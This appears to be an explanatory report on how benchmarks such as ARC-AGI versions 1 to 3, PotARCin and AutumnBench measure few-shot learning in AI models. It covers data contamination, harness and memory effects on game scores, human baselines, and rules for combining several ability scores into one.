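Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity after it had read the demonstrations. In the layer where the effect was strongest, activity was more similar for two puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for two that used different operations in 73 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure barely changed when the team compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model apparently represents what a rule does as well as how the grids look, but the team did not show that the model uses this information to answer.

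Mondorf and colleagues ran a separate experiment to isolate the effect of having few examples. They trained a small vision network from scratch on the three demonstrations of every puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles. When they trained it on 24 demonstrations of each puzzle, it solved all ten in 58 per cent, more than any of the language models did with three. With enough examples, the network could read the grids, apply the rules and write the answers, so the shortage of examples caused most of its failures.

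Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested whether models can do anything else with a rule besides filling in a grid. Their benchmark, PotARCin, has five tasks for each puzzle:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work out an input that would produce a given output.

They used the 400 public training puzzles from version 1 and 50 they wrote themselves. The table shows the percentage of puzzles for which each model drew the correct grid and the percentage for which it passed all five tasks.

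| Model | Version 1: grid | Version 1: all five | New puzzles: grid | New puzzles: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 58 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 38 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 47 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73 | 21 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 39 | 17 | 2 |

Kimi K2.5 drew the fewest correct grids but passed all five tasks about as often as Claude, so ranking models by correct grids alone can be misleading.

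However, passing five tests is bound to be harder than passing one. If Gemini's successes on the five tasks had been unrelated, it would have passed all five for 40 per cent of the version 1 puzzles, fewer than it did. The team also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tasks. It failed at least once 25.5 per cent of the time when given each of the five tasks once, and 20.2 per cent of the time when given a single task five times. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from inconsistency on the same task, and only a few from the change of task.

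The models also began each task in a new conversation and had to find the rule again. A model may therefore have failed because it guessed a different rule the second time, rather than because it couldn't reuse the first. Even when a model had written a program that fitted all of a puzzle's examples, it made up an incorrect new pair in 16 per cent of cases and worked out the wrong input in 10 per cent. People make mistakes too, so these figures would be easier to interpret if people had done the same tasks.

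### How new a hidden puzzle is

ARC-AGI tests few-shot learning only if its puzzles are new to the solver. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on similar ones. Suppose a model has learned 200 operations, such as filling a shape or letting objects fall, and a hidden puzzle combines two of them. There are 19,900 possible pairs, and about 15 well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to identify the right one. The model only has to recognise the parts of a new combination. A solver that had never seen the operations would also have to work out what they are.

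Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, accept that something like this has happened to versions 1 and 2. They think that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, still depends on how well a model's training covers the subject. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are ARC-AGI's colour codes, but the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither colours nor the benchmark. The model had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training.

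The public and hidden puzzles are so alike that studying the public ones helps with the hidden ones, a problem ARC Prize calls "overfitting on knowledge". Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much this overfitting had raised scores or whether developers had done it on purpose.

In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues measured part of the effect by replacing the ten digits in the public evaluation puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "#". The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, averaged over two runs, fell from 79 to 65 per cent on version 1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on version 2. The choice of digits is arbitrary, so a solver that relied only on the demonstrations should have scored the same. But part of the drop may have occurred because strings of punctuation are harder for language models to read.

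Defenders of the benchmark can reply that the hidden sets still contain new rules. People write every puzzle by hand, each puzzle follows its own logic, and official scores come only from hidden puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't tell a model what to do with the green cells. Secrecy is harder to guarantee for commercial models, because ARC Prize has to send the puzzles used to test them to the companies' servers, while the puzzles that decide the competition stay private. Even a puzzle that stays secret may combine familiar operations.

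Scores do fall on puzzles from other sources. On the 50 puzzles written for PotARCin, GPT-5.4 drew 31 per cent of the grids correctly, compared with 84 per cent on version 1. Claude Opus 4.6 drew 64 per cent correctly, compared with 88 per cent on version 1. The eight language models tested by Mondorf and colleagues averaged 54 per cent on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31 per cent on the new puzzles.

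These drops may be partly because the puzzles are harder. Beger, Yi and Mitchell estimate that theirs are harder than version 1 and easier than version 2. They kept a puzzle if at least one colleague solved it, and did not measure how well people do on average. In ConceptARC, a count is usually shown as a separate bar, while in the generator's puzzles it is often shown as stripes over the input grid, which may be harder to produce.

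### People and frontier models

People make many mistakes on these puzzles. They scored an average of 64 per cent on the public evaluation set of version 1, according to earlier research that Beger and colleagues cite, and 73 per cent on ConceptARC with one attempt per grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell searched a large collection of human attempts at the easier training puzzles and found wrong answers to 374 of the 400.

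ARC Prize's figure of 100 per cent for people on version 2 means that at least two of the two to ten testers who tried each puzzle solved it, not that the average tester solved every puzzle. If ten people try a puzzle that only a quarter of the population can solve, there is about a 75 per cent chance that at least two of them will solve it.

Frontier models now do better than the average person on both versions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on version 1 and 90.4 per cent on version 2 in July 2026, matching the previous best results. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 also scored above 90 per cent on both. With scores this high, the two versions can hardly distinguish between the best models.

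Scores rose quickly. The best entry in the 2024 competition scored about 54 per cent on version 1, and o3 scored 88 per cent that December on a different hidden set. When ARC Prize announced the results of its 2025 competition, the best commercial model it had verified on version 2 was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6 per cent. The best competition entry passed 90 per cent in 2026, according to Faisal.

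### How much of the rise is better few-shot learning

Exposure to the puzzles can't fully explain the high scores. The public puzzles of version 1 had been online for five years when o3 appeared, and earlier language models had probably seen them too but scored much lower. GPT-5.2 also kept most of its version 1 score when symbols replaced the digits. It scored 65 per cent in this unfamiliar notation, about the same as the average person scores with coloured grids.

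Part of the improvement came from more proposing and checking of answers. In late 2025 the company Poetiq built a harness, the software around a model that controls what input it gets and which tools it can use. The harness had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers in response to feedback. This raised the model's score on version 2 from 31 to 54 per cent with no extra demonstrations, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. This counts as better few-shot learning if efficiency means learning more from the same examples, as in Chollet's definition, but it looks much less efficient if the cost of computing is included.

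Other gains have less to do with few-shot learning. A system trained on similar puzzles can recognise some rules instead of working them out. Cognizant's small specialised network did well on version 1 this way but poorly on version 2, so such training explains high scores on version 1 more easily than on version 2. Copying large grids more accurately would also raise a system's score, even if it got no better at finding rules.

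Better few-shot learning probably accounts for much of the rise on version 1, at least for rules built from familiar operations. The jump from 38 to 90 per cent on version 2 is harder to explain, because developers had already had its public puzzles for months, and the experiments with symbols and newly written puzzles used earlier models. A fairer comparison would give older and newer models the same newly written puzzles in an unfamiliar notation, with the same computing budget and a button for copying the grid.

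## What interactive game benchmarks measure

The designers of a static puzzle choose the examples the solver learns from, but in everyday life people often have to find their own, for example by pressing the buttons on an unfamiliar ticket machine. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026, tests this skill with simple video games that have no instructions or stated goal. The best AI models scored below 1 per cent at first and reached 100 per cent in November. They had become much better at the games, but part of the rise came from software that let them remember what they had already worked out.

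### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left out words, numbers and familiar signs such as green for "go", and avoided similarities to existing video games. There are 135 games, 25 of them public. Each has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

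The foundation names four abilities that the games require. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one of the public games, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer to such a game might use the four abilities like this:

- **Exploration:** she presses each key and notices that one small square moves.
- **Modelling:** she concludes that she controls this square and that walls stop it.
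- **Goal-setting:** she guesses that an odd-coloured cell in the corner is the exit.
- **Planning and execution:** she chooses a route past the patrols, and changes it when one of them turns unexpectedly.

Modelling a game is much like finding the rule of a static puzzle. Interactive games mainly add exploration, because the player chooses which examples to see. Suppose there are 16 possible explanations of what a switch does. If each test rules out half of the remaining explanations, a player needs four tests. If each test rules out only one, she may need 15. Both players draw correct conclusions from what they see, but the second explores inefficiently.

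The designers also tried to prevent players from succeeding by luck or by reusing solutions from other games. They generally rejected levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, although they were more lenient with the first level of a game. They considered two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test roughly applies the idea behind Chollet's formula, which measures knowledge by the length of programs.

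### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to complete a level, compared with people. Thinking and calculating are free, and only moves in the game count. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the player takes $a$, the score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A player who takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent. Twenty moves would earn 25 per cent, and a player who beats the baseline can earn up to 115 per cent. (The formula printed in the paper squares the limit as well, which would allow about 132 per cent, but the text gives 115.)

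Later levels count for more. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has $n$ levels and the player completes the first $k$, the score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first fraction stops extra credit on early levels from making up for unfinished levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

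Suppose a model plays a game with six levels, weighted from 1 to 6. It matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and fifth, which earns a quarter of the credit for each, and never finishes the sixth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25)/21, or about 39 per cent, although it completed five of the six levels. A model that finishes only the first level, at human pace, scores less than 5 per cent. If it did that in one game out of ten and scored zero in the rest, its benchmark score would be about 0.5 per cent, the best result when ARC-AGI-3 came out.

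Chollet defended the formula in an online discussion reproduced by qiksolve, saying that it was meant to discount brute force and reward solving the harder levels, and that it was based on a standard measure from robot navigation. Squaring does discount brute force, since a program that tries moves at random until something works scores almost nothing.

The formula has a weakness as a measure of few-shot learning, though, because it doesn't separate the moves a player spends learning a level from the moves she would need anyway. Suppose a level takes 30 moves for an informed player, who already knows it, 40 for a typical newcomer and 60 for a model. The model scores 44 per cent, although it spent 30 moves on learning and the newcomer spent only 10. If an informed player needed only five moves, the same 30 and 10 extra moves would give the model 18 per cent. ARC Prize estimates how many moves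 an informed player needs, but doesn't use this figure in the score.

Limits on testing costs can also distort scores. Testing a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so under the April 2026 rules ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline number of moves on a level. ARC Prize considers the effect negligible, because a level that took so many moves would earn at most 4 per cent anyway. But a stopped model also never reaches the later levels. In a six-level game, a model that needed six times the baseline on the second level and matched people on every other level would score 91 per cent if allowed to continue, but 5 per cent if stopped. The rule could therefore underrate a model that explores thoroughly at first and then plays well.

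### How people did

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Each person came for 90 minutes, got one attempt at each game they played, and was paid $115 to $140 plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans score 100 per cent, which, as with version 2, means only that at least two people completed each game.

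Most individuals did much worse than that. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145 (42 per cent) ended with the player completing the game. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder.

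A participant in the discussion with Chollet objected that a test can't show whether something has general intelligence if the average person scores below 50 per cent on it. Failing the games doesn't rule out general intelligence, and neither does failing version 2. But the games can still show whether a person or a model learns them in fewer moves, even if neither finishes them all.

ARC Prize has also changed the human baseline. At launch, it was the number of moves the second-best tester took on each level. In April, ARC Prize replaced this with the median among testers who completed the level, because the old baseline depended too much on luck. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the best players. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for each level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that players who otherwise beat the baseline could make up for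 one poor level. Together, the changes raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

The new baseline still leaves out everyone who failed a level. On the last level of bp35, it is based on two of 14 people. "Human level" on this benchmark therefore means the pace of a typical successful player, which is faster than a typical person would manage.

### From below 1 per cent to 100

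In the summer of 2025, before the full release, ARC Prize held a small competition with three hidden games. The winning program scored 12.58 per cent. It used a small neural network to predict which moves would change the picture, and tried those moves, relying on chance to reach a solution. At the full release in March, the best general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on a different, larger set of games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10.

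In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the next generation of models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18 per cent. The foundation reviewed 160 recordings of their games together with their written reasoning. It traced the low scores to three recurring kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Two months later, OpenAI's researchers looked for similar faults in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that the test software caused much of its confusion.

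Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent on 9 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent two weeks later and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The table shows some of the percentage scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, alongside each model's score on the static puzzles of version 2.

| Date (2026) | Model | Version 2 | Version 3 |
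|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

A high score on static puzzles doesn't guarantee a high score on the games. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are about two points apart on the static puzzles of version 2 and 70 points apart on the games of version 3. The games evidently require more than finding a rule from examples that somebody else has chosen.

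The scores in the table are not all comparable, however, because GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 played with different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent without mentioning the difference in harnesses.

### The same model with two kinds of memory

ARC Prize keeps its standard harness simple so that models from different companies play under the same conditions. OpenAI found two problems with the version that GPT-5.6 Sol used in July. After every move, the harness deleted the private reasoning that the model, like other reasoning models, produces before it replies. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has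 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record had room for only about 42 grids, and a single level can take 50 moves.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grew too long, it had the model continue from a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings as long as they are available to all users and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He adds that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

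When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward whatever notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's private reasoning and summarised long records. The table shows Astra's scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

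| Effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

This is close to a natural experiment, because the model and the games were the same and only the memory differed. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the other. It could evidently work out nearly all of the games from a short period of play. With the standard harness, it must often have lost what it had worked out and had to recover it from its notes and the visible record.

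The standard score therefore measures few-shot learning together with the ability to keep track of what the model has learned. Astra's notes could be very good, recording objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented for each game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". But to write such notes, the model has to decide on every move what will matter later, and it loses anything it leaves out.

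An odd result in the table supports this reading. With the standard harness, Astra scored half as much at low effort as it did with no reasoning. A model that can't reason in private has to think in its visible reply, which the harness carries over to the next move. At low effort, Astra may have done some of that thinking in its private reasoning, which the harness deleted. This is only a guess, but the drop is hard to explain otherwise.

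The experiment isn't perfectly controlled, because the adapter changes two things at once. OpenAI also trains its models to work with both, so the standard harness puts them in unfamiliar conditions. Preserved reasoning can't explain the whole gain, because the adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points with effort set to none, when there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve. Better records of earlier play probably account for much of that increase.

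Better memory doesn't explain the whole rise in scores between July and September. With the standard harness, OpenAI's best score on the semi-private games rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in eight weeks. With reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra reached 99.9 per cent on the harder semi-private ones. Preserving reasoning helps little if a model can't work out the game. Outside testers can't see what a developer used in training, so some of Astra's advantage might come from practice on similar games.

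ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Writing useful notes is a real ability, and an office worker who takes over someone else's files depends on it. But the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing how people and models learn a new game. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

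The choice of harness also changes how models compare. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon score 97.72 and 97.46 per cent on ARC Prize's results page. Faisal reports that with the standard harness, Fable scores 81.2 per cent and Argon 49.8 per cent, while GPT-6.2 Astra drops from 100 to 70.3 per cent. Fable and Argon seem about equally good at learning the games, but Fable does much better when it has to rely on its notes.

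### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than people to explore them. But with the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

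This is the strongest evidence so far that a general AI model can match people at learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience. In Chollet's terms, moves measure experience, and both people and models were playing each game for the first time. Their priors remain unknown, as in every comparison between people and language models. ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

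Counting moves also doesn't measure how much thinking goes into each one. A player can imagine fifty moves for every one she makes, and a model can do so for as long as someone pays for the computing. Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. If efficiency is defined by money, people were still well ahead in September.

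### Harnesses built for the games

The Provider Adapter is general-purpose software, but other harnesses contain ideas people developed specifically for these games. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. With it, a leading model solved all three games that were public at the time, in about as many moves as people take.

ARC Prize later tested the Duke harness on games the team had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On bp35, the model scored zero either way. The foundation concludes that a harness designed around known games doesn't help with unfamiliar ones, so its results are weak evidence of progress towards AGI.

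The test shows that a harness can make an enormous difference on one game and none on another, but not that all of the difference came from human knowledge of the games. ARC Prize names three games that the researchers worked with, and tr87 isn't one of them. If the researchers really had not seen tr87, the harness helped with at least one unfamiliar game, and we still need to explain why it helped there and not on bp35. Few people finished bp35, but its difficulty isn't enough to explain the result, because at least ten of the 14 testers completed six or more of its nine levels.

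The Duke test does support ARC Prize's point that scores on public games mean little. To make the same point, the foundation published a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games. Specialised preparation can also raise scores on hidden games. Entrants in the 2026 competition could design their systems for ARC-AGI-3, and the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Yi-Chia Chen's team was 1.40 points behind. Those systems learn new games, but their designers knew what kind of game to expect.

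When Astra could write code, it did some of this design work itself. For the maze game tu93, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added three more for fighting guards, predicting patrols, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The human testers had neither a code editor nor a notepad, so this result should be credited to the model and its tools together. But the result also weakens the distinction between what a model learns and what its harness supplies, because the model in effect built its own harness while learning the game.

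### What a winner may not have learned

A player can win a game without understanding all of it. For example, someone who finds a safe route through a maze may never learn what the guards do when they see her, but she would still get full marks on ARC-AGI-3. AutumnBench, which Archana Warrier and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests that kind of knowledge directly, using 43 small grid worlds where objects move and interact according to hidden rules.

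AutumnBench separates learning from testing. The player first explores a world freely, with no goal or score and without knowing what the later task will be. She then faces a task in a changed version of that world. The task is to predict the hidden part of a sequence of pictures, to bring the world into a given state, or to notice that one of the rules has changed.

Planning towards a given state resembles playing ARC-AGI-3, but the other two tasks test abilities that ARC-AGI-3 may not require. Exploring without a goal is also harder to do well, because the player can't concentrate on what helps her win. It is closer to how a new employee looks around an office before anyone gives her work.

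Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and three then-leading models, and the people did better. Giving the models more computing power helped in some worlds and not in others. These results are from 2025, before models could play ARC-AGI-3 at all, so they don't show how a model like Astra would do. They do suggest a way to test its success. If Astra has learned how the guards in tu93 behave, it should be able to predict what they would do in a maze it has never had to cross, and notice when their rules change.

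## How to score progress when several abilities are involved

AutumnBench sets three kinds of task, and a player may be good at predicting a world but poor at noticing when its rules have changed. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much the strength makes up for the weakness. In a test of general intelligence, that decision can settle in advance whether few-shot learning counts as necessary.

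### Four ways to combine ten scores

Suppose a test covers ten abilities, one of which is few-shot learning, and scores each from 0 to 100 per cent. One system gets zero on few-shot learning and 100 on the other nine, and a second system gets the reverse. The arithmetic mean is 90 for the first system and 10 for the second. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero, as it does for both systems here. A tester could also report only the lowest score, which is zero for both, or only the highest, which is 100 for both.

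| Rule | Everything except few-shot learning (%) | Only few-shot learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score | 100 | 100 |

If the overall score is the geometric mean or the lowest of the ability scores, a system without few-shot learning scores zero, so few-shot learning is necessary. But so is every other ability on the list, even hearing. Few-shot learning is sufficient only if the overall score is the highest ability score, which would make hearing sufficient too.

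With the arithmetic mean, whether few-shot learning is necessary depends on the pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system AGI only if it scores 100 per cent, which makes all ten of their abilities necessary. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, the first system would pass without any few-shot learning.

The way testers group abilities also affects the score. Hendrycks and colleagues include few-shot learning in on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 70 per cent despite getting zero for adapting when a rule changes. That 70 per cent is a weighted arithmetic mean, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* gives the weighted geometric mean as 19 per cent. Averaging reasoning to 70 per cent before applying a strict rule to the ten abilities therefore hides the zero for adaptation.

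A low total therefore can't be evidence that general intelligence requires few-shot learning, because the total reflects the tester's assumptions. Evidence would have to come from the tasks that a system fails without it.

### Means from lenient to strict

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which appeared in October 2025, replaces the arithmetic mean with a whole family of means, in which the number $p$ controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses:

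$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The $s_i$ are a system's $n$ scores. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when $p$ is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. When $p$ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, and as $p$ falls further, it approaches the lowest score. A system with scores of 90 and 10 has an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. For a system with two scores of 50, all three means are 50.

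The coherence measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the two OpenAI models that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. (The 58 for GPT-5 is a point above the total they now list.)

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

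GPT-5 has a zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean ought to be zero. It is 16 per cent because the calculation replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. This gives the system that lacks only few-shot learning a geometric mean of 25 per cent and a coherence score of about 38. If the replacement were a hundredth, the figures would be 63 and 56. No test is precise enough to distinguish a millionth of an ability from a hundredth of it, so much of the score of a system with a zero comes from an arbitrary choice.

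The paper also simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent on memory storage instead of 0. This change adds three points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from 16 to about 54. How large the improvement looks therefore depends on which mean is used.

In a second analysis, of 17 ordinary benchmarks, models with similar averages differed sharply in coherence. The paper also cites GPT-5's scores on version 2 of ARC-AGI, about 10 and 18 per cent in two configurations, which are closer to its coherence score of 24 per cent than to its average of 58. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things. The best models now score above 90 per cent on version 2, and a model could do that while storing nothing between conversations, which would keep its coherence score low.

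### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

Strict scoring rules give odd results for people. A deaf mathematician would score zero for hearing, so their geometric mean would also be zero. H.M.'s would be zero too if his ability to store new memories counted as zero, although most people would call him generally intelligent. Under the arithmetic mean, each would lose about a tenth of the total.

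The coherence measure also ranks some machines strangely. A system that scores 40 per cent on all ten abilities gets 40, while one that is perfect at everything except few-shot learning gets 38, even though an employer would nearly always want the second. Reporting only the lowest score has the further problem that chance errors pull it down. If a system's true level is 80 on all ten abilities and each measurement is typically off by five points, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 72.

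The argument for strict scoring, in which strength in one ability can't fully offset weakness in another, comes from engineering and psychology. In engineering, the weakest component often limits the whole machine. In psychology, a severe imbalance between a person's abilities usually goes with difficulties in daily life. Some tasks do work this way. Someone who has to read a form and then act on it will fail if she can't do one of the two, however good she is at the other. In other tasks, people can compensate for a weakness, as when a clerk with a poor memory writes things down. A system that is poor at few-shot learning can likewise make up for it with more examples when they are plentiful, but not when only three exist.

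A better approach would be to take a representative sample of the work people do and count how much of it a system completes. Strengths would then offset weaknesses as much as they do in practice. But the count wouldn't show why the system fails at the rest.

### Isolating few-shot learning

The most direct method is to plot performance against the number of examples. Imagine two systems that get 10 per cent of a new kind of task right without examples and eventually level off at 90. After $n$ examples, each scores

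$$90 - 80 \times 2^{-n/h}$$

where $h$ is the number of examples it needs to halve the remaining gap. System A needs one and system B needs eight.

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (%) | 10 | 50 | 70 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| System B (%) | 10 | 17 | 23 | 33 | 50 | 70 | 85 | 90 |

Systems A and B score the same with 64 examples. With three examples, A scores 80 per cent and B scores 28. A reaches 70 per cent after two examples, and B after 16.

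The score without examples matters just as much. A third system might score 75 per cent with no examples and 80 with three. It would tie with A after three examples, but its score would have risen by five points, compared with 70 for A. Versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI report only scores with the demonstrations, so they can't distinguish a system like this from A. Running the same puzzles without the demonstrations would help, because a solver that still gets the grids right must already have known the rules or the puzzles.

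Testers can also supply one ability and see what changes. The studies that gave models descriptions of the grids did this for perception, and the harnesses that preserved a model's reasoning did it for memory. A tester could do the same for few-shot learning by stating the rule. If a model then solves most of the puzzles it had failed, it had failed those puzzles because it couldn't find the rule.

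ASI-Bench, a benchmark of 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields, allows a similar experiment. It has four levels of guidance, from the full method down to only the objective and the data. According to a press release by the Swedish company Unizen AI, the 18 combinations of model and software in the benchmark paper averaged about 51 out of 100 with the full method and 27 without it. Much of their performance therefore depended on being given a method that someone else had worked out. Unizen's own program had the highest score in the comparison, which stayed just under 80 at every level because the program never reads the guidance. Unizen's engineers had built a separate mathematical model for each task, so the score is not evidence that the program can find a method itself.

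Supplying two abilities together can raise a model's score by more than the sum of the gains from supplying each alone. Suppose a model reads half of all grids correctly and finds the rule for half of those, so it solves 25 per cent of the puzzles. Giving it perfect descriptions of the grids would raise its score to 50 per cent, as would giving it the rules. Giving it both would raise the score to 100 per cent.

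Another method is to pair tasks that differ only in how new they are. A tester could set 50 tasks in a familiar spreadsheet program, and the same 50 in a version with renamed commands, rearranged menus and three worked examples. If people drop from 80 to 76 per cent and a model from 90 to 60, the model depends far more on familiarity. The human scores are needed because part of the model's drop might come from the second version being harder. Replacing digits with symbols in ARC-AGI puzzles was a simple experiment of this kind. But outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on, so they can't be sure which version is new to it.

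Testers should record how a system was prepared next to its score. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes preparing a system for particular games from preparing it for this kind of game, for instance by training it on thousands of imitations. Its official list is meant for systems that have had neither kind of preparation.

Costs need to be recorded with the same care. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game, but notes that this falls to 0.067 cents if one counts only the electricity needed to power a brain for the length of a game. People were therefore either 27 times or half a million times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's best run, although the second figure compares a company's prices with the cost of energy alone.

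### Fixed tests and moving ones

One of the two main ways to track progress over the years is to give every new system the same fixed battery of tests, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Everyone can then interpret a rise from 27 to 57 per cent in the same way. But developers can train for known tests, and once the best systems approach 100 per cent, their scores are too close to show which is better.

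ARC Prize replaces each benchmark once AI has largely solved it. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt says version 2 goes further into what people can do and AI cannot. The aim is to measure what *ARC-AGI-3* calls the "residual gap" between AI and people.

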